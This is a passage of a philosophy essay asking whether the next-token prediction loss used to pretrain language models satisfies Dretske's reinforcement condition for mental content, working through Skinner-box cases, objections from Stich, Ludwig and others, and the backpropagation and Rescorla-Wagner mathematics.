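# Whether next-token prediction error counts as reinforcement in learning theories of mental content

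## What learning theories of content claim, and how a language model is pretrained

A theory of mental content is meant to explain what makes an internal state of a person, animal or machine about one thing rather than another. A state's *content* is what it represents, which determines the conditions under which it is correct. The thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms, and it is false if none are forming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022), a full theory has to explain both why a state has any content and why it has the particular content it does. On learning theories of content, which are historical, a state has its content because learning gave it the function of indicating some condition, or of causing some behaviour when that condition holds.

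Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are an awkward case for learning theories of content, even though nearly everything these models can do is learned. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of that learning, the model only predicts the next piece of an existing text, and nothing in the procedure looks much like the food a rat gets for pressing a bar.

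### Correlation and the possibility of error

Smoke coming from the windows of a house makes it likely that there is a fire inside. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses this example to introduce a broad sense of correlation, in which one thing's being in a certain state raises the probability that another thing is in a certain state. An internal state that correlates reliably with some condition is an *indicator* of that condition. Many things outside the mind indicate conditions in the same way. Tree rings indicate growth, as Stich (1990) observes in *Building Belief*, and a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, provided that animals in the neighbourhood don't press doorbells.

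The philosopher Fred Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) sets a stricter standard. A signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability of its being so is one. Dretske allowed for fixed background conditions. A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is petrol in the tank, assuming that nobody has tampered with the gauge and its spring has not gone slack. By this standard, information cannot be false. In a theatre with a stage-smoke machine, smoke does not indicate fire, because the machine may have produced it. If someone sees stage smoke and runs for the exit, the only mistake is their inference that there is a fire, since the smoke never carried that information.

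A belief can be false without its content changing, which is hard to explain by correlation alone. On what philosophers call the crude causal theory, a state represents that a cat is present if and only if the presence of a cat always causes it. If Joan sees a small fox and thinks that there is a cat, we want to call this an error. But on the crude theory the state cannot mean *cat*, because a fox has just caused it. The best remaining candidate is *cat or small fox*, which makes Joan's belief true. The same happens with every would-be error, because the content expands to include whatever caused the state. This is called the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Jerry Fodor.

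Much the same difficulty arises for artificial networks. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise it against researchers who find that different models arrange their internal states in similar ways and infer that the models are converging on a representation of reality. They argue that similar patterns of covariation do not determine what any of the states represents, and provide no way to tell an accurate representation from noise or error. For example, if a state of an image model occurs with dogs in daylight and occasionally with a horse in bad light, these correlations do not determine whether the model's response to the horse is an error.

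Shea keeps the notion of error, rather than simply recording correlations, because error helps explain why behaviour fails. A man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire as they normally do at one location while the rat is at another, and the rat sets off in the wrong direction and does not reach the food. We can understand each failure by comparing what the state represented with how things actually were. A theory of content therefore has to allow for misrepresentation, and most writers on the subject think a theory that cannot do so has failed.

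### Functions and where they come from

These theories add *function* to correlation. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, but fails to perform that function. So an internal state with the function of indicating cats can occur when there is no cat, and it then fails to perform its function. In brief, Dretske's later proposal is that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something.

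This only helps if we can say what it takes to have a function without appealing to anyone's intentions. The usual answer is that an item's function depends on its history. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Larry Wright held that X has the function Z when Z results from X's being there and X is there because it has that result. The broken gland is a problem for the first condition. Later writers kept the second and tied it to selection, so that an item's function is the effect for which some selection process retained items of its kind.

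Natural selection is the standard case. When something small and dark moves past a frog, its visual system produces a signal that makes the tongue dart out. Frogs have this arrangement because it helped their ancestors catch food. Design is another source. Many pieces of metal bend with the temperature, but Stich says the strip in a thermostat is different because a designer put it there to indicate the temperature. Similarly, Dretske says the blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use it to carry that information. It still means water on a map whose maker got the coastline wrong.

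In learning, the function arises within a single individual's life. Dretske's 1983 example is a child learning what a bird is. Adults show the child birds and things that are not birds, with "some kind of appropriate feedback", until something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that learning developed for birds. The child's belief is false because of that state's history. Dretske says little here about the feedback, which could be praise or an adult supplying the right word.

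An indicator normally indicates many conditions at once, but a representation is supposed to have only one of them as its content, or at least not all of them, so function also has to select among them. Stich doubts that it can. He imagines a dog, Fido, whose owner, Clyde, beats him when drunk, and who has learned to hide in the basement when he hears Clyde fumbling with the lock. The state that sends Fido downstairs indicates the sound, but it also indicates that Clyde is drunk, that he is in a nasty mood, and that he will beat Fido unless Fido hides. Stich finds nothing in the ordinary notion of a function that picks out one of these. Anyone who ascribes content to a language model will meet the same problem in a new form, because any state in the model that indicates a fact about the world does so by indicating something about the words.

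### Systems with no evolutionary history

Language models have no biological ancestors, and no evolutionary history like the frog's explains their internal states. Landau and Keren conclude that a theory which grounds content in evolutionary history alone will have trouble with them. They compare the models with Swampman, from a thought experiment by Donald Davidson in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. Swampman behaves just as a person would, but he has no past, so if functions come from the past, his states have no functions and therefore no content. Many people find this hard to accept. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman starts out without settled content but replies that he can acquire it once he has begun to act, get feedback and settle into patterns that succeed.

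Learning matters for the case of language models because, on Shea's account, feedback can give a behaviour a function whether or not evolution favoured the outcome. For example, a volunteer in an experiment learns to press a different key for each of two pictures because correct presses earn points that can be exchanged for money. The points explain why the volunteer has the habit, which is enough to give it a function even if nobody can explain why money motivates people.

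Not all learning fits this pattern. Shea also considers an infant who learns to recognise a new face without feedback. The new capacity has the function of tracking that person, but it inherits this function from an evolved mechanism for learning faces. In classical conditioning, where an animal just learns that one stimulus goes with another, the new association inherits only the very unspecific function of tracking something useful. A language model has no evolved mechanism to inherit functions from. It has designers, but Shea sets design aside when he looks for the origin of content, because a designer's intentions are themselves mental states with content. In any case, nobody designs the model's individual internal states. If those states have functions of the kind a learning theory needs, the functions must come from training, so the kind of training matters.

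### How pretraining works

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its *weight*. Each unit multiplies the values it receives from other units by the weights of the connections, adds them up, and passes on a result. The units' values for a given input are the network's activations. Activations are momentary and differ from one sentence to the next, while the weights persist and change only in training. So the internal states that might have content are patterns of activation, but learning changes the weights, which affect which patterns arise and what they cause.

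The model operates on *tokens*, which are whole words or parts of words. Its designers fix a vocabulary of tokens, and software splits every text into a sequence of them. Given a stretch of text, called the *context*, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to", after which a trained model might give "be" the highest probability.

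For example, linguists and computer scientists use a test sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". The model has to divide its probability among all possible next tokens, including "is" and "are". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, but the subject, "keys", is plural. Suppose that early in training the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6, "are" 0.3, and the rest of the vocabulary 0.1 in total. The next token in the training text is "are". The training program computes a single number, the loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to "are". It then works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made "are" more probable, and moves the weight a little in that direction.

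One such adjustment makes almost no difference, but the program makes one at every position in every passage of a corpus of websites, books, articles and computer code that often runs to trillions of words. The context at each position is the author's original text, even where the model would have predicted something else. Over many sentences with plural subjects, the adjustments can produce a pattern of activation that occurs when the subject is plural and raises the probability of "are". Millière and Buckner cite experimental evidence that something like this happens. When researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

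Pretraining produces a *base model*. It can continue a text plausibly, by producing a token, adding it to the context and predicting again, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. The chatbots that companies offer in 2026 have been trained further. Developers usually train the base model on selected examples of prompts and good responses, then adjust it based on its own responses. In the procedure that Millière and Buckner describe, people rank several responses, and the training favors the sort that they ranked highly. A common way to do this is to turn the rankings into a numerical reward and change the weights so that responses with high rewards become more frequent. Training by reward resembles the conditioning of animals fairly closely, and what a learning theorist says about it need not hold for pretraining. A finished chatbot is therefore poor evidence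 about what prediction alone can do for content, because both pretraining and the later training have shaped its internal states.

Saying that a base model merely predicts tokens doesn't settle anything either. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. They reject it for claims about reasoning and other capacities. But the objective bears more directly on content, since on a learning theory a state gets its content partly from how it came to do what it does.

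When the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 but the next word is "are", the training program compares the model's probabilities with the word already in the text and changes the weights so that "are" will be a little more probable in similar contexts. In reinforcement experiments, a rat gets food for pressing a bar, and a volunteer at a keyboard gets points. Learning theories of content require that a state come to control what a system does through the consequences of its doing so, and that those consequences depend on whether the condition the state indicates obtains. Is prediction error a consequence of that kind, or only a way of adjusting a network until its outputs match a text?

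## The reinforcement condition in Dretske's theory

Dretske gave reward a central place in his theory of content in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which is mainly about how reasons can explain what people do. When Fred walks into the kitchen, we might say that he wanted a drink and thought there was a beer in the fridge. A biologist could explain the same event by the nerve impulses that made his muscles contract. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe the worry this raised for Dretske, which is that if the biologist's explanation is complete, Fred's reasons seem to have nothing left to explain. Dretske replied that the nerve impulses explain why Fred's legs moved when they did, while his reasons explain why he is organised so that this kind of internal state moves his legs in that way. Learning by reward matters to the theory because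 through it an animal's organisation comes to depend on what its internal states indicate.

### The rat in the Skinner box

Dretske's standard case is a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a light, a bar and a food dispenser. Pressing the bar produces food only when the light is on. Let F be the condition that the light is on, M the movement of pressing the bar, and C a state of the rat's visual system that occurs when the light is on. C indicates F before any training, as it would in any rat with working eyes, but it does not yet cause M.

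Sooner or later the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives. After enough repetitions, C causes M, so the rat presses when the light goes on. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited C as a cause of M. It recruited C rather than another of the rat's internal states because C indicates the condition in which pressing brings food. Dretske holds that C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and so comes to represent that the light is on. He also counts C as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", because he thinks of beliefs as maps by which we steer, meaning that the state must carry information and the animal must use that information to act.

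Dretske explains this "because" by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause starts a process, while a structuring cause arranges things so that the trigger has the effect it has. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement and the hardware and programming are structuring causes. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend's house where the garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. We could know every detail of this triggering explanation without knowing why the friend connected a thermostat to the garage door, which might have been to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke.

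In the rat, the light triggers the press by way of C, and a neuroscientist could in principle trace every step from the retina to the paw. The rat's past explains why C leads to pressing rather than to scratching or to nothing, and part of that explanation is that C indicated the light. Without this structuring explanation, C's relation to the light might be as irrelevant to the rat's behaviour as the meaning of an opera singer's words is when her voice shatters a glass, a case Rupert uses in *Representation and Mental Representation*. The glass breaks because of the sound.

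Recruitment is also meant to make error possible. Suppose a state occurs in someone when a cow is present and sometimes when a horse is. By Dretske's strict standard, the state carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse. But suppose the state also came to control the fetching of a milking stool, which succeeded with cows and never with horses. On Rupert's reading of Dretske, those past successes give the state the function of indicating cows, so it is in error when a horse sets it off.

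### Desire and reward

Food reinforces pressing only if something in the rat makes food matter to it, since a rat that has just eaten its fill has little use for another pellet. Dretske uses desire to explain why the food matters. Let M be the movement, here pressing, and R its result, here food. According to Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Dretske identifies a pure desire for R with the animal's tendency to form a link from an indicator to M if M brings about R when that indicator is present. The rat wants food, in this basic sense, because getting food strengthens whatever connection led to it.

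The desire is therefore also part of the structuring explanation. C causes M partly because C indicated the light and partly because the rat was in a state that made food reinforcing. These two factors correspond to Fred's belief about the fridge and his wish for a drink in the ordinary explanation of his trip to the kitchen.

This notion of desire does not require pleasure or feeling. On a generous reading, any system with the right tendency to form links has a pure desire for whatever strengthens them. However, the tendency must belong to the system that learns.

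### Four clauses

Dretske did not divide the condition into parts. The following four clauses are an analysis of his story, which makes it possible to examine a case that fits some of the story and not the rest:

1. Output: the system produces M.
2. Contingency: what follows from M depends on whether F obtains.
3. Credit: this strengthens the link from C to M because C indicated F.
4. Receptivity: it does so owing to a state of the system itself.

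The output clause comes from Dretske's view that behaviour is a process in which an internal state causes a movement. If the experimenter pushes the bar down with the rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not pressed the bar. If the system produces no M of its own, C has nothing to gain control over, and its content has no behaviour to explain. C need not produce M from the start. The rat's first presses are unrelated to the light, and C begins to cause presses only later.

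Contingency requires the food, R, to be more probable given both M and F than given either M without F or F without M. In the simplest Skinner box, food always comes when the rat presses with the light on, and never otherwise. If every press produced food, whether or not the light was on, the rat would learn to press, but the fact that C indicates the light would not explain why. If food came whenever the light was on, the rat would not need to press, and the food would not be a consequence of pressing.

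The credit clause excludes cases where both of these clauses hold but C came to cause M for a reason unrelated to what C indicates. Suppose a small injury to the rat's brain joins C to M before the food has had any effect. C now indicates the light and makes the rat press at the right time, but it causes the pressing because of the injury, not because it indicates the light. On Dretske's theory, C has no function of indicating anything, at least until reward begins to maintain the link.

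A nervous system can strengthen a connection because of what one end of it indicates, even though indication is a relation to something outside the animal. Lockery and Stich show how this can happen using the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. Sensory neurons from different parts of the siphon connect to the motor neurons that pull in the gill. When experimenters paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, the slug's gill responses to that neuron became stronger, and its responses to an unpaired neuron did not. The change took place at the synapse between the sensory and motor neurons, where nothing has to register what the sensory neuron indicates. But in a slug that learns from touches to its skin, the neuron active before each shock is the one that indicates the preceding touch, and this explains why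 its connection grows stronger.

Lockery and Stich conclude that the physical details do not matter as long as what C indicates explains why learning selected this C rather than another. Learning may create a new connection or strengthen a weak one. This allows for artificial networks, which learn only by changing the strength of existing connections.

Without receptivity, Dretske could not account for desire, which is half of the explanation by reasons, and he would lose the contrast between the rat and the thermostat. An electrician can connect a thermostat to a heater because the metal strip indicates the temperature, but it is the owner who wants a warm house. Similarly, if an experimenter rewired the rat's brain after each successful press, the link from C to M would grow stronger for the experimenter's reasons rather than the rat's. The consequences of M have to affect the link through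 some state of the rat, such as its hunger.

### Pavlov's dog

The *Aplysia* experiment used classical conditioning, in which the reinforcing event does not depend on what the animal does. Pavlov's dog got its meat powder after the bell whether or not it salivated. In operant conditioning, the reward depends on the animal's movement. Lockery and Stich used the classical case partly because neurobiologists in 1989 knew little about the mechanism of operant conditioning. They also argue that the difference does not affect the structuring explanation, because in both cases learning selects, from many candidates, the C that indicates the stimulus that goes with reinforcement, and connects it to M.

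If they are right, a state can gain control of a movement because of what it indicates, even if the movement has no useful consequences. The dog's case appears to satisfy credit, and also receptivity if the meat's effect depends on the dog's hunger. But it fails contingency, because the meat does not result from salivating. A philosopher could accept this and drop the consequences of M from the theory.

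I think Dretske has a reason to keep the consequences of M in his account. In a passage that Rupert quotes, he says that facts about what indicators indicate plausibly explain behaviour only when we come to learning "whose success depends on the deployment and use of internal indicators". The rat's presses succeed or fail depending on the light, whereas the dog's salivation can't succeed or fail in this way, because it has no effect on whether the meat comes. Without the consequences of M, we can still explain why C causes M, but not why M was a good thing to do when F obtained.

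### The many things that C indicates

C indicates much more than that the light is on, and the reinforcement condition has to select among these things to give C a definite content. In the apparatus Stich describes, the experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and also closes switch B, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. So C indicates that the light is on, that A is closed and that B is closed. It also indicates that the experimenter is in the lab, that the city's power grid is working, that pressing the bar will produce a piece of Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Stich is happy to exclude the power grid, but he can't decide between most of the others, just as he couldn't in the case of Fido, a dog who hides when he hears his drunken owner at the lock.

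According to Lockery and Stich, Dretske holds that C has the function of indicating whichever condition explains why C causes M. In Stich's apparatus, that condition is not clearly the light. If someone cut the wire to the bulb, pressing would still produce food whenever A was closed. Strictly, then, the food depends on switch B, so the contingency clause favours B. The credit clause favours the light, because C responds to light and indicates the state of the switches only through it. The two clauses fit the same condition only if the light makes the food available, or if we treat everything that reliably goes with the light as one condition.

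*Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson 1996) sets out a further reply from Dretske. Certain bacteria in northern oceans have a magnetic sensor that makes them swim towards magnetic north, which takes them down and away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. The sensor could indicate either magnetic north or the safer water. Suppose we add a light sensor that produces the same avoidance near the bright surface. Neither the magnetic field nor the light is then necessary for the response, and Dretske concludes that the internal state has the function of indicating the condition of the water. A critic may say that it indicates *magnetic north or light*. Dretske answers that an animal capable of learning keeps associating new stimuli with the old ones, so this list of alternatives would keep changing, but we take a representation's content to stay the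 same.

The reply helps only partly with Fido, because several routes to the same state can show that its content lies beyond the stimulus but not how far beyond. If Fido also learned to hide at the smell of whisky, his state would be unlikely to represent the sound of the lock. But the smell and the sound both go with Clyde's drunkenness, his nasty mood and the coming beating, so the second route does not show which of these the state represents.

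Stich raises another puzzle, about indication itself. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and birds learn to avoid them. Viceroys taste fine but look like monarchs, so the birds avoid them too. Where there are only monarchs, a bird's internal state indicates monarchs, and where both are common it indicates *monarch or viceroy*. Stich asks what it indicates where viceroys are rare. According to Richardson, Dretske replied that indication requires perfect reliability, so the state indicates monarchs only where there is no chance of mistaking a viceroy for one. Richardson objects that a strong wind could always blow in a viceroy. If Dretske means that the chance of error must be negligible, he needs to say how small that is, and he admitted that he had no principled answer. The four clauses require only reliable correlation, which avoids the demand for certainty, but how reliable the correlation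 must be is still vague.

### Evidence from partial reinforcement

Lockery and Stich use the same butterflies and an example from operant conditioning to argue that Dretske's notion of function assigns the wrong contents. Not every monarch tastes foul, but the bird learned to avoid monarchs from the ones that do, so Dretske's answer seems to imply that C represents only *noxious monarchs*. By the same reasoning, if a rat gets food for only some of its presses while the light is on, C would represent only the flashes of light during which pressing brings food. But the rat goes on pressing during the other flashes, and the natural explanation is that it has learned about the light in general.

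They think the opposite option is no better. If C represents everything that triggers it, the bird's state represents both monarchs and viceroys and can never be wrong.

A defender of Dretske can answer the argument about the rat by treating contingency as a matter of probability. Suppose that a press brings food half the time when the light is on and never when it is off. Pressing is then more likely to bring food when the light is on, which is enough to explain why C came to cause M. The rewarded flashes do not differ from the others in any way that affects C, so C's indicating the rewarded flashes in particular cannot explain its recruitment. On this reading, C represents the light, and we should expect the rat to persist.

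The butterfly case is harder because monarchs and viceroys don't differ in any way that affects the bird's C either, yet we want to say that the bird makes a mistake when it avoids a viceroy. The defender has to appeal to the consequences, as in Rupert's case of the cow and the horse, because eating monarchs sometimes led to a foul taste and eating viceroys never did. But a rule based on consequences also favours noxious monarchs over harmless ones, which makes the bird's content too narrow. A rule that ignores differences C cannot detect gives the right content for the rat, but it implies that the bird makes no error. The condition as Dretske states it doesn't specify how to combine the two rules.

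### Whether content does the explaining

Ludwig accepts for the sake of argument that learning gives C its function, and asks whether the function can then explain the behaviour. On Dretske's account, C has the function of indicating F only once learning has recruited it to cause M. By then C already causes M, so the function can't explain why it does. C causes M because it indicated F during training, which was true before C represented anything. Ludwig illustrates the difficulty by substituting Dretske's definition into an ordinary explanation. "C causes M because C represents F" becomes "C causes M because C causes some bodily movement because it indicated F", which includes the fact it is supposed to explain.

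The explanation may not even need C's general correlation with the light. The link formed through a series of occasions on which C occurred, the light was on, the rat pressed and food came. If C had coincided with the light on those occasions by luck, the rat would have learned the same thing. This suggests that the link grew because C occurred *together with* F, not because C indicated F, which threatens the credit clause in particular.

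A reasonable reply is that a rat learns over many trials, and luck could explain only one or two coincidences. C kept occurring at the right moments because it was reliably connected with the light. This general fact explains the pattern, even though the particular occasions were the causes.

Ludwig's own point is harder to avoid. He considers the reply that content is relevant because it points to the earlier facts that really explain the behaviour, and asks why we should not just cite those facts. Richardson discusses a related charge of circularity from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, and answers it by distinguishing two levels of recruitment. A simple mechanism recruits a state because of what it indicates, which gives the state a function. A more sophisticated system can then recruit the state for a new purpose because it already has that function, so in this case the content comes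 before what it explains. Dretske made a similar proposal, though Richardson thinks Dretske could not consistently combine it with his other commitments.

These objections do less damage to a theory of what fixes content than to Dretske's defence of the view that reasons cause behaviour. A state could get its content from its learning history even if, as Ludwig argues, that history rather than the content explains what the state now causes. Someone who wants to know what a state in a language model represents can therefore use the reinforcement condition without first settling how reasons cause behaviour.

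Ludwig's objection from what he calls the plasticity of behaviour concerns the reinforcement condition because it challenges the idea that there is a single movement M. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may insult you back, hit you, plan your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. If C was recruited to cause one movement, its recruitment does not explain the others. Dretske could say that learning recruits C to play a role in combination with other states, but Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement is then no longer a model of how this happens. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour* (1996), Dretske answered a similar complaint from Andrew Melnyk about novel behaviour. He maintained that the account could be extended to such cases, and pointed to the sixth chapter of his 1988 book. The difficulty is likely to arise for any system in which one internal state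 contributes to many outputs.

### Why learning, and not evolution or design

The frog's visual signal and the thermostat's metal strip both seem to be indicators that gained control because of what they indicate. Daniel Dennett, who wrote about Dretske's theory in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), holds that human minds get their meaning from natural selection much as robots get theirs from engineers. Anyone who takes this view will ask why an indicator must gain control through learning.

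Lockery and Stich, like Shea, set design aside because it relies on a designer's own mental states. Evolution has no beliefs, so this reason does not apply to it. The best case for treating evolution differently from learning is that the frog's signal was ready to control its tongue before the frog had met a fly. The connection came from genes the frog inherited because of what other frogs' signals had indicated, so what its own signal indicated played no part in forming it. The rat's C, however, gained its control because of what C itself indicated during that rat's life. This difference matters if we want an individual's own representations to explain its behaviour. If we only want to know what a state represents, it is much less clear why the history has to belong to the individual, and many of the theories of content that rely on biological functions do not require it.

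Ludwig doubts that history of either kind belongs in an explanation by reasons. He says that if we became convinced someone had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still be comfortable explaining her actions by her beliefs and desires. Like the Swampman case, this is an objection to all historical theories, not only those based on learning.

Rupert keeps Dretske's idea that an indicator becomes a mental representation through its part in a certain kind of process, but he does not require the process to be one of reward. He thinks it can be, for example, the backpropagation of error, which a language model's training program uses to calculate how to change each weight.

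## What the next-token loss changes, and whether the change depends on what internal states indicate

Rupert allows that backpropagation can give a state its content. If it can, then on a theory like Dretske's, the changes backpropagation makes to a network should depend on what the network's internal states indicate. We can check whether they do, because a single formula for the loss determines which way each weight moves in pretraining.

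### The loss and the error at the output

At each position in a text, the loss is

L = −log p(y)

where y is the token that actually came next, p(y) is the probability the model gave it, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 if the model gave the real token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it one half, and 4.61 if it gave it one in a hundred.

Before it has any probabilities, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Call the score of token k zₖ. The network turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

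pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. If we put this into the formula for the loss, we get L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z(y), where z(y) is the score of the real token. The training program needs to know how fast the loss rises as each score rises. Calculus gives a simple answer, which is the error at the output for token k:

pₖ − yₖ

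Here yₖ is 1 if k is the real token and 0 if it is any other.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third one comes next. The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. The errors are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. A positive error means the score was too high, so training lowers the scores of the first two tokens and raises the score of the third. It lowers the first more than the second because the model gave the first a higher probability.

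### Credit for internal states

The scores come from units inside the network, and the program has to calculate how much each unit contributed to the error. According to LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations*, the mathematics behind backpropagation showed that the error of a hidden unit (one between input and output) is the weighted sum of the errors sent back to it from the output units.

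In the three-token example, a hidden unit whose links to the three tokens have strengths of 1, 0 and 2 would have an error of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 + 2 × (−0.8) = −1.1. The minus sign means that the loss would have been lower if the unit had been slightly more active. The program therefore changes the unit's incoming links so that it will be more active in similar contexts. It changes each link in proportion to the activity of the unit at the other end. It then does the same for the layer below, and so on down to the input. Nobody has to specify what a hidden unit should respond to, because its error depends only on how its activity affected the loss.

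In a language model, a state can also affect the loss at much later tokens. As Millière and Buckner explain, the transformer, the dominant design for these models, represents each token as a list of numbers. It refines this list from layer to layer using attention, which updates each token's numbers with a weighted combination of information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". A model that predicts the next token can draw only on earlier tokens, since otherwise it could copy the answer.

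Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and consider the state that the network forms at "keys". The next token is "to", and it makes hardly any difference to the probability of "to" whether there is one key or several. Three positions later, at "cabinet", the model has to predict the verb. If attention carries the number of "keys" to that position, the state formed at "keys" affects the probability of "are". Backpropagation then follows the same connections in reverse, so the loss at "are" contributes to the error of the state at "keys". In general, the error of a state formed at position s is a sum over its own position and every later one in the passage:

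∂L/∂hₛ = Σₜ ∂Lₜ/∂hₛ, for all t ≥ s

where hₛ is the activity of the state, Lₜ is the loss at position t, and ∂Lₜ/∂hₛ is how fast that loss rises as the activity rises.

The training signal is token-level in the sense that each loss scores the prediction of one token. But training adjusts the weights that produce an internal state according to how that state affects every prediction in the rest of the passage, which may be thousands of tokens long. The state affects later predictions through the model's internal connections, not through its earlier predictions, because the training text continues the same way whatever the model predicts.

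### Why a link grows

Let h be the activity of a unit and wₖ the strength of its link to the score of token k. The unit adds wₖ × h to the score, so the program changes the link by

Δwₖ = η h (yₖ − pₖ)

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. If the unit is silent, the link does not change. If the unit is active and token k comes next, the link grows, and it grows more if the model gave k a low probability. If the unit is active and some other token comes next, the link shrinks in proportion to the probability the model gave k.

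A single change of this kind shows only that the unit was active when a certain token came. Indication is a matter of what generally goes with what, so we need the average over a great deal of text. Writing E for this average, and using the fact that the average of a product is the covariance plus the product of the averages, we get

E[h(yₖ − pₖ)] = Cov(h, yₖ − pₖ) + E[h] × E[yₖ − pₖ]

The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they have no linear relationship. Suppose the model has already learned how common each token is, which it can do with a unit that is always active. Then pₖ is right on average, so E[yₖ − pₖ] is zero and the last term disappears. This leaves the covariance of the linked unit's activity with yₖ − pₖ, the part of the token's occurrence that the model does not yet predict.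 The link grows, on average, to the extent that the linked unit tends to be more active when token k is more likely than the model predicts.

Suppose that 40% of the sentences in a corpus have plural subjects, that the verb is always "are" after a plural subject and "is" after a singular one, and that the model has learned only these base rates, so it gives "are" a probability of 0.4 in every sentence. Then yₖ − pₖ for "are" is 0.6 in sentences with plural subjects and −0.4 in the rest. The following table gives the average change, leaving out the learning rate, in the link from each of three units to "are". Each unit's activity is always 0 or 1.

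| Unit | From plural subjects | From singular subjects | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active for every plural subject and no singular one | 0.4 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Right 90% of the time on each kind of subject | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216 | 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.024 | 0.192 |
| Active at random in half of all sentences | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.12 | 0 |

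In each case the total is 0.24 × (a − b), where a is the share of plural subjects for which the unit is active and b is the same share for singular subjects. A random unit's total is zero however often it is active, because its a and b are equal. A unit that is active for all singular subjects and no plural ones has a total of −0.24, so its link to "are" weakens and becomes negative, while its link to "is" grows.

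What a unit indicates also determines the final strength of its links. When the unit that is right 90% of the time is active, the odds that the subject is plural are 6 to 1, and when it is silent they are 2 to 27. If the unit is the model's only source of information about number, its links stop changing once the model's probabilities match these odds. Its activity then raises the log odds of "are" over "is" by the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds, which is log 81, or about 4.4. For the random unit the ratio is 1, so the increase is 0.

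So the link grows because the unit indicates a plural subject, in the sense of "because" that Dretske needs. If we make the unit a worse indicator and change nothing else, the link grows more slowly and ends up weaker. If we remove the indication altogether, the link has no tendency to grow.

This also makes the reply to Ludwig's worry about lucky coincidences somewhat more precise. Luck can strengthen a link over a few sentences, but the random unit in the table typically deviates from zero by about 0.035 when averaged over 100 sentences and by about 0.0003 over a million. The reply is weaker where a model is trained on the same passage many times, because a coincidence in that passage recurs each time. Millière and Buckner note that language models memorise some of their training text word for word. A state that helps to reproduce a memorised passage may have gained its role because it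 was active at the right point in that passage, without indicating anything more general.

C can also be a pattern of activity across many units, which is the natural candidate when information is spread over many units, as researchers often find it is. If we measure how strongly a pattern is present by a weighted sum of the units' activities, the same calculation applies to that sum, and the pattern gains influence over a token to the extent that its presence covaries with the remaining error. For a link between two hidden units, the error of the receiving unit replaces pₖ − yₖ. The sending unit then gains influence to the extent that it is active when more activity from the receiving unit would have lowered the loss.

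Millière and Buckner suggest that next-token prediction puts strong selection pressure on internal states to track the grammatical roles of words. This pressure favours whatever covaries with the remaining error, including grammatical roles.

### When another unit already does the work

A good indicator may gain no control, because the covariance is with the *remaining* error. Suppose the 90% unit has settled, and a second unit then appears that is active on exactly the same occasions. When the second unit is active, the model already gives "are" a probability of 6/7, which is correct on average. The error in these sentences therefore averages zero, and the second unit's link does not grow, even though the unit indicates a plural subject as well as the first one does.

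Psychologists know a similar effect in animals as blocking. In experiments of the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock. He then presented the noise together with a light before the same shock. Afterwards the rats showed little fear of the light alone, even though it had reliably preceded the shock, while rats without the earlier training with the noise did come to fear it. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with the rule

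ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the association between one stimulus and the reinforcer, ΣV is the total strength for all the stimuli present, λ is the maximum total strength the reinforcer can support, and α and β set the speed of learning. Once the noise has brought the total up to λ, the light cannot gain any strength. The rule has nearly the same form as the network's, with λ in place of yₖ and ΣV, the animal's total expectation, in place of pₖ. The main difference is that the network turns its total into a probability.

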